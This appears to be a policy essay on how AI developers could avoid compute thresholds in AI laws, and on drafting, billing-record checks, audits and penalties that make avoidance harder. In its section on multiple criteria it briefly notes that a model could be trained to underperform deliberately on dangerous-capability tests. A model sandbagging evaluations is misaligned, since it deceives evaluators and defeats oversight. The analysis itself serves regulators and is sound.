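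The Community Reinvestment Act encourages banks to lend in the areas where they take deposits. A reform in the 1990s made it more demanding for banks with more than $250 million in assets. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Strategically Staying Small* (2022) reports significant clustering of banks below that figure from 1996 to 2004, but none from 1986 to 1993, before the reform. The lack of earlier clustering makes it unlikely that $250 million was simply a natural size for a bank.

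Companies also rearrange their business around thresholds in banking. According to the International Center for Law & Economics (2026), financial technology companies run their card business through banks with less than $10 billion in assets partly because those banks are exempt from the cap on card fees.

### What carries over to AI

The statistical method would not work for AI developers, because it needs thousands of companies. Epoch AI's list of 33 models above 10^25 operations covers just 12 developers, and many of its estimates are off by a factor of about two, so outsiders could not detect a cluster of models just below the threshold. A regulator could, however, investigate every developer near the threshold, which the French labour inspectorate could never have done with its firms.

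Companies have the most incentive to avoid a threshold when they would otherwise be just above it. A French firm can stay at 49 employees by not hiring one more person, but a developer planning a run of 10^26 operations would have to cut it by 90% to stay below the EU's threshold, and its model would probably be much worse. The incentive is also greater at a low threshold than at a high one. If compliance costs $5 million, as in the earlier illustration, it adds about 70% to the computing cost of a 10^25 run at Heim and Koessler's price, but only 7% to that of a 10^26 run.

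Staying below a fixed threshold also becomes a greater disadvantage over time. If the largest training runs keep growing fivefold a year, the gap between them and the runs of a developer that holds its own constant grows 125-fold in three years. Better algorithms would make up part of the difference.

Large training runs are harder to hide than a few employees because other companies hold records of them, such as chip orders, electricity bills and rental contracts. In France, accurate payroll data already existed, but the authorities did not use it to enforce the duties tied to headcount. An AI regulator could likewise fail to use cloud companies' records.

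### Drafting against avoidance

A threshold's main weak points are work the law doesn't count, work divided between companies or models, and figures nobody checks. The table lists seven clauses that address them. Several of the quoted phrases come from the AI Act's recitals, as reproduced in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*. Recitals guide interpretation but do not create duties.

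| Clause | What it makes harder | A law or bill that has it | One that lacks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cumulative counting | Dividing training into phases that are each below the threshold | EU AI Act: "activities and methods that are intended to enhance the capabilities of the model" | Executive Order 14110, whose interim test did not mention later training |
| Derived models | Treating an altered copy as a new, small model | SB 1047, vetoed: "covered model derivative" | Executive Order 14110, whose interim test did not mention altered copies |
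| Affiliates | Moving revenue to a sister company | SB 53: revenue "together with its affiliates" | EU AI Act's Article 51, which counts by model |
| Duties from the planning stage | Waiting until after release to count | SB 53: a developer that "intends to use" enough compute | AI Kill Switch Act, which requires earnings from the previous year |
| Records | Claiming that nobody knows the figure | EU AI Act: developers document their "computational resources" | SB 53's definitions |
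| Penalties for false figures | Lying at no cost | EU AI Act: fines for incorrect or misleading information | Executive Order 14409, which is voluntary |
| Power to designate | Methods the drafters did not foresee | EU AI Act: "capabilities or an impact equivalent to those captured by the set threshold" | SB 53 |

Broad counting needs a limit, and developers can dispute which runs fall within it. Under the AI Act's wording, a developer can say that it intended a run as research rather than to improve the model. A record of the run's purpose made before it started would be better evidence than a later explanation. This is another advantage of duties that start at the planning stage. If a developer forecasts 1.1 × 10^25 operations and later reports 9.8 × 10^24, the regulator knows to ask about that model.

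SB 53 expressly joins affiliates for revenue but not for compute. A drafter could cover affiliates, contractors and foreign data centres with one sentence:

> Computation counts toward a model's total regardless of who performs it, who pays for it or where it takes place.

American banking law makes it a crime to split cash transactions to avoid the $10,000 reporting threshold. An AI law could similarly count separate training activities together if the developer separated them mainly to avoid the law's duties. This rule would cover avoidance methods the drafters did not foresee, but the regulator would have to prove the developer's purpose.

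Record-keeping rules can be circular. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* notes that the AI Act exempts open models from its transparency duties unless they pose systemic risk. A developer that believes its open model is below the threshold may therefore not have to keep the records that would show whether it is right. A law could avoid this by requiring developers to keep compute logs starting at a much lower level, such as a tenth of the main threshold. Developers could game the lower threshold too, but few would rearrange a training run to avoid saving logs.

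### Who can check a reported figure

Cloud companies are the best outside source of data on the use of rented chips, because they already record chip-hours for billing. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations per second, so reaching the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations would take roughly 2.8 million chip-hours at full speed, or half that in 8-bit arithmetic. A customer that used less than the lower figure in total cannot have crossed the threshold. At 40% utilisation, the 2.8 million chip-hours would rise to about 7 million, so billing records can rule out most customers but cannot show whether a customer in between crossed the threshold.

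*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* says billing records are usable now but incomplete, because each provider sees only its own customers and nobody bills a developer for chips it owns. It describes a proposal for providers to add up each customer's chip-hours and issue warnings at set fractions of a threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code. A customer could still divide its work among several providers, so a regulator would have to combine their reports to detect this.

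Other technical checks are weaker. Software can distinguish AI training from other work with 95% accuracy in cooperative settings, but nobody has systematically tested it on customers trying to disguise their work. Electricity use can reveal a large data centre but not what it is computing. H100 chips contain counters that track operations, but engineers designed the counters for debugging, not to resist tampering. Secure meters would take an estimated 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread, so they are unlikely to settle disputes before the early 2030s.

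Auditors can make cheating harder by comparing a developer's logs with its suppliers' invoices instead of reviewing the logs alone. But the FRONTIER Act would require annual audits only of large frontier developers, so a company that wrongly claims to be below the compute threshold would never have to hire an auditor.

Whistleblowers can help expose false compute figures, since the engineers who run a large training job know roughly how big it is. According to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, many existing protections apply only to employees who report violations of the law. An employee who reveals a false compute figure is therefore safer if the law requires companies to report compute accurately. The report also raises the question of whether to protect contractors, who may see chip orders and power bills that could indicate the size of a training run.

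Regulators rely on self-reporting mostly because these checks are incomplete or do not exist yet. The United States started to build an alternative with Executive Order 14110, which called for reports on computing clusters above 10^20 operations per second, equivalent to about 100,000 H100s at full speed, and for cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers. The Commerce Department had only proposed the detailed rules when President Trump revoked the order. The state laws that followed rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to the American Enterprise Institute, and all three come from the developer.

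### Are several criteria harder to game?

A threshold is harder to game when exceeding any one of several criteria is enough to trigger the rule, because a developer must then hide, for example, its compute, energy use and benchmark scores rather than its compute alone. If the rule applies only when all the criteria are met, the developer needs to get below just one of them.

The extra criteria must also be hard to manipulate. A developer could train a model to do badly on a known test of dangerous abilities, and evaluators already find such tests unreliable even when developers aren't trying to deceive them. Energy use and spending are better additions because suppliers and accountants keep their own records of them.

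Critics of broad criteria reply that companies will dispute vague wording instead of gaming it. A company cannot stay just below an "overall assessment", but it can dispute one for years, as MetLife did with its designation. Disputes are still a smaller problem than gaming when the regulator makes the decision, because the company has to present its evidence openly, whereas a company that games a number may never attract attention. Vague criteria work worst when the company applies them to itself, since it can resolve each doubt in its own favour without telling anyone.

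The EU's combination of a numerical threshold and a power to designate models below it seems the hardest to game. The threshold settles most cases, and the power to designate means developers gain less by staying just below it. That power deters gaming only if the Commission finds the models kept just below the threshold, so it depends on the same checks as the threshold does.

### When a fallback rule creates a new incentive

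A fallback rule removes the incentive to withhold data if it burdens a developer that doesn't report at least as much as reporting the true figure would. If the law gave unmeasured models only the basic duties, a developer whose model belonged in the highest tier would gain by losing its records. A substitute figure creates the same incentive when it is lower than the true one.

An exception for honest accidents is fair, but developers could exploit it by making deliberate carelessness look like bad luck. The law could limit the exception to developers that kept a backup with an outside company or filed an estimate before training began.

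The more serious risk is that a developer will report a false figure instead of withholding the true one. Suppose the duties cost €5 million and the law treats missing figures as above the threshold. A developer above the threshold gains nothing by withholding its figure, but it saves €5 million if it reports a figure just below the threshold and nobody finds out. If the regulator finds out, the developer pays for the duties and a fine.

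With a fine of €15 million, lying costs less on average than honesty if the chance of discovery is below 25%. The EU can fine larger companies up to 3% of their turnover, so a company with a turnover of €5 billion could be fined up to €150 million, and lying would cost it less on average only if the chance of discovery were below about 3%. The deterrent is therefore weakest for smaller companies, which are also more likely to be near the threshold. With no fine, lying costs less on average unless discovery is certain, and the French firms were roughly in that position.

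A harsh fallback rule needs penalties for false figures and a realistic chance of detecting them. It should also apply when a developer supplies a number but no records to support it. Otherwise, a developer could escape the rule by submitting a guess.
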